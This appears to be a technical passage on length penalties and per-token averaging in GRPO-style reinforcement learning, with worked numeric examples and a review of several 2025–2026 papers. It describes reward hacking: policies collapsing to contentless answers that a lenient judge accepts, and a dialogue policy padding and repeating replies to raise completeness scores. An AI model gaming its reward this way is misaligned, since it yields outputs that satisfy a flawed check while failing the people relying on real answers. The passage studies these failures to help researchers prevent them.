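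Penalizing length only above a threshold removes the incentive to shorten answers that are already a reasonable length. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system based on GRPO, applies no penalty up to a set length, then increases it steadily to 1. A single threshold can still be too low for hard problems. When Li and colleagues gave no reward to answers over 4,000 tokens, a small policy did about as well as under ordinary GRPO on one mathematics test, but scored 32.5 instead of 41.0 on harder competition problems. *DLER* (2025) found that a similar limit left hard questions with no rewarded answers, so easy ones dominated training. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the policy's answers settled at about 2,000. To correct this, *DLER* filters out prompts that are too easy or too hard.

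If the length penalty applies only to accepted answers, a blank has no advantage in a group where every answer is wrong, because all of them earn 0. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) uses this approach and limits the penalty so that a long correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. GRPO can partly undo that protection. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), three correct answers earn 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20 after the penalty, and three wrong ones earn 0. The penalty lowers the longest correct answer's advantage from about +1 to −0.17, so training discourages that answer. The paper's method weakens the reinforcement of long correct answers but never makes it negative.

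The effect of this kind of penalty depends on which answers the judge accepts. Suppose a yes-or-no judge accepts a correct 400-token answer and the contentless answer "Thought process:", and rejects two wrong answers. Without the penalty, both accepted answers have an advantage of +1. With it, the correct answer gets a reward of 0.80 and the contentless one almost 1, so their advantages become about +0.77 and +1.21, and the penalty favours the answer the judge should have rejected.

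Some methods turn off the length penalty when the policy performs badly. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes one that stops penalizing length when accuracy drops. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) applies the penalty only to the groups with the highest share of correct answers. But if the judge accepts answers with no content, measured accuracy rises as the policy collapses, so the penalty stays on.

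Li and colleagues multiply the reward instead of subtracting from it:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in its group. An answer that earns 0 still earns 0 however short it is, and the formula also works with scores between 0 and 1. This is the control that kept Qwen3-8B's answers near their original length.

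A length penalty does not correct a reward that is already too high for a blank. With $\alpha$ at 0.33, the setting for mathematics, the 55% judge would give the 400-token answer 0.33 and the blank 0.45. With the much smaller value for chat, 0.00133, the answer would still score higher than the blank, at 0.55. As blanks become more common, they also lower the group's average length, which increases the penalty on genuine answers.

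### How GRPO averages over tokens

GRPO can treat short and long answers differently even without a length penalty. Leaving out the limits on how far each update can go, its standard objective is

$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{n_1} + \dots + \frac{S_G}{n_G}\right), \qquad S_i = A_i\,(\rho_{i,1} + \dots + \rho_{i,n_i})$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, $n_i$ is its length in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of its token $t$ divided by the old one. Every answer has the same total weight, so each token in a short answer counts for more. *DAPO* averages over all the tokens in the group instead:

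$$\frac{S_1 + \dots + S_G}{n_1 + \dots + n_G}$$

The table compares the weights in a group with three 400-token answers and a four-token contentless answer.

| Averaging | Each token, contentless | Each token, long | Whole answer, contentless | Whole answer, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per answer (GRPO) | 6.25% | 0.06% | 25% | 25% |
| Per token (DAPO) | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.3% | 33% |

Under standard GRPO, each token of the contentless answer has 100 times the weight of a token in a long one. Training therefore quickly makes the contentless answer more common if the judge accepts it, and suppresses it just as strongly if the judge rejects it. Averaging over tokens weakens both effects, so it might slow a collapse, but a contentless answer with a positive advantage would still become more common.

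*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that the standard average, which divides by answer length, favours short answers among the correct ones, and proposes removing that division. Among wrong answers, the average favours long ones, because they receive a weaker penalty per token. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in a small Qwen3 model, whose wrong answers tended to be longer than its correct ones.

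*DAPO* reports that averaging over tokens prevented unhealthy growth in answer length, while *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it produced longer answers than GRPO, with no reliable gain in accuracy. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the effects of accepted and rejected answers on length roughly cancel in ordinary GRPO. They may not cancel when a judge accepts most of the contentless answers in a group, because nearly all the very short answers then push length in the same direction.

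### A length reward in a dialogue study

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a policy to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The policy and the pointwise judge both started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The judge received the person's real reply as a reference answer and gave each prediction two scores from 0 to 1, one for similarity of meaning and one for including all the information in the real reply. The policy was trained with the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by answer length.

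The combined score rose to about 1.4, or 1.8 when the policy reasoned before replying. But when two people compared 100 of each policy's replies with the real ones, neither policy won any of the comparisons. The untrained model had a win rate of 36.5%.

The policies had learned to write very long replies, repeat recent lines word for word, restate details of the conversation and ask needless questions. Some replies listed several possible lines in parentheses. The completeness score may have encouraged this, because extra text can only increase the chance of covering what the real reply contained.

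The researchers added filters that stopped some of the simpler exploits. They also added a reward based on length, but this introduced new exploits. They don't give the reward's formula or name the new exploits, so the study can't show whether shorter replies became empty. The same exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use as the training judge.

Dropping the judge and training the policy to assign a higher probability to the real replies did work. With reasoning, that policy had a win rate of 49.75% against the real replies, close to the 50% expected if raters couldn't tell them apart. This method needs no length control, because a blank or padded reply gets no reward unless it makes the person's actual words more probable.
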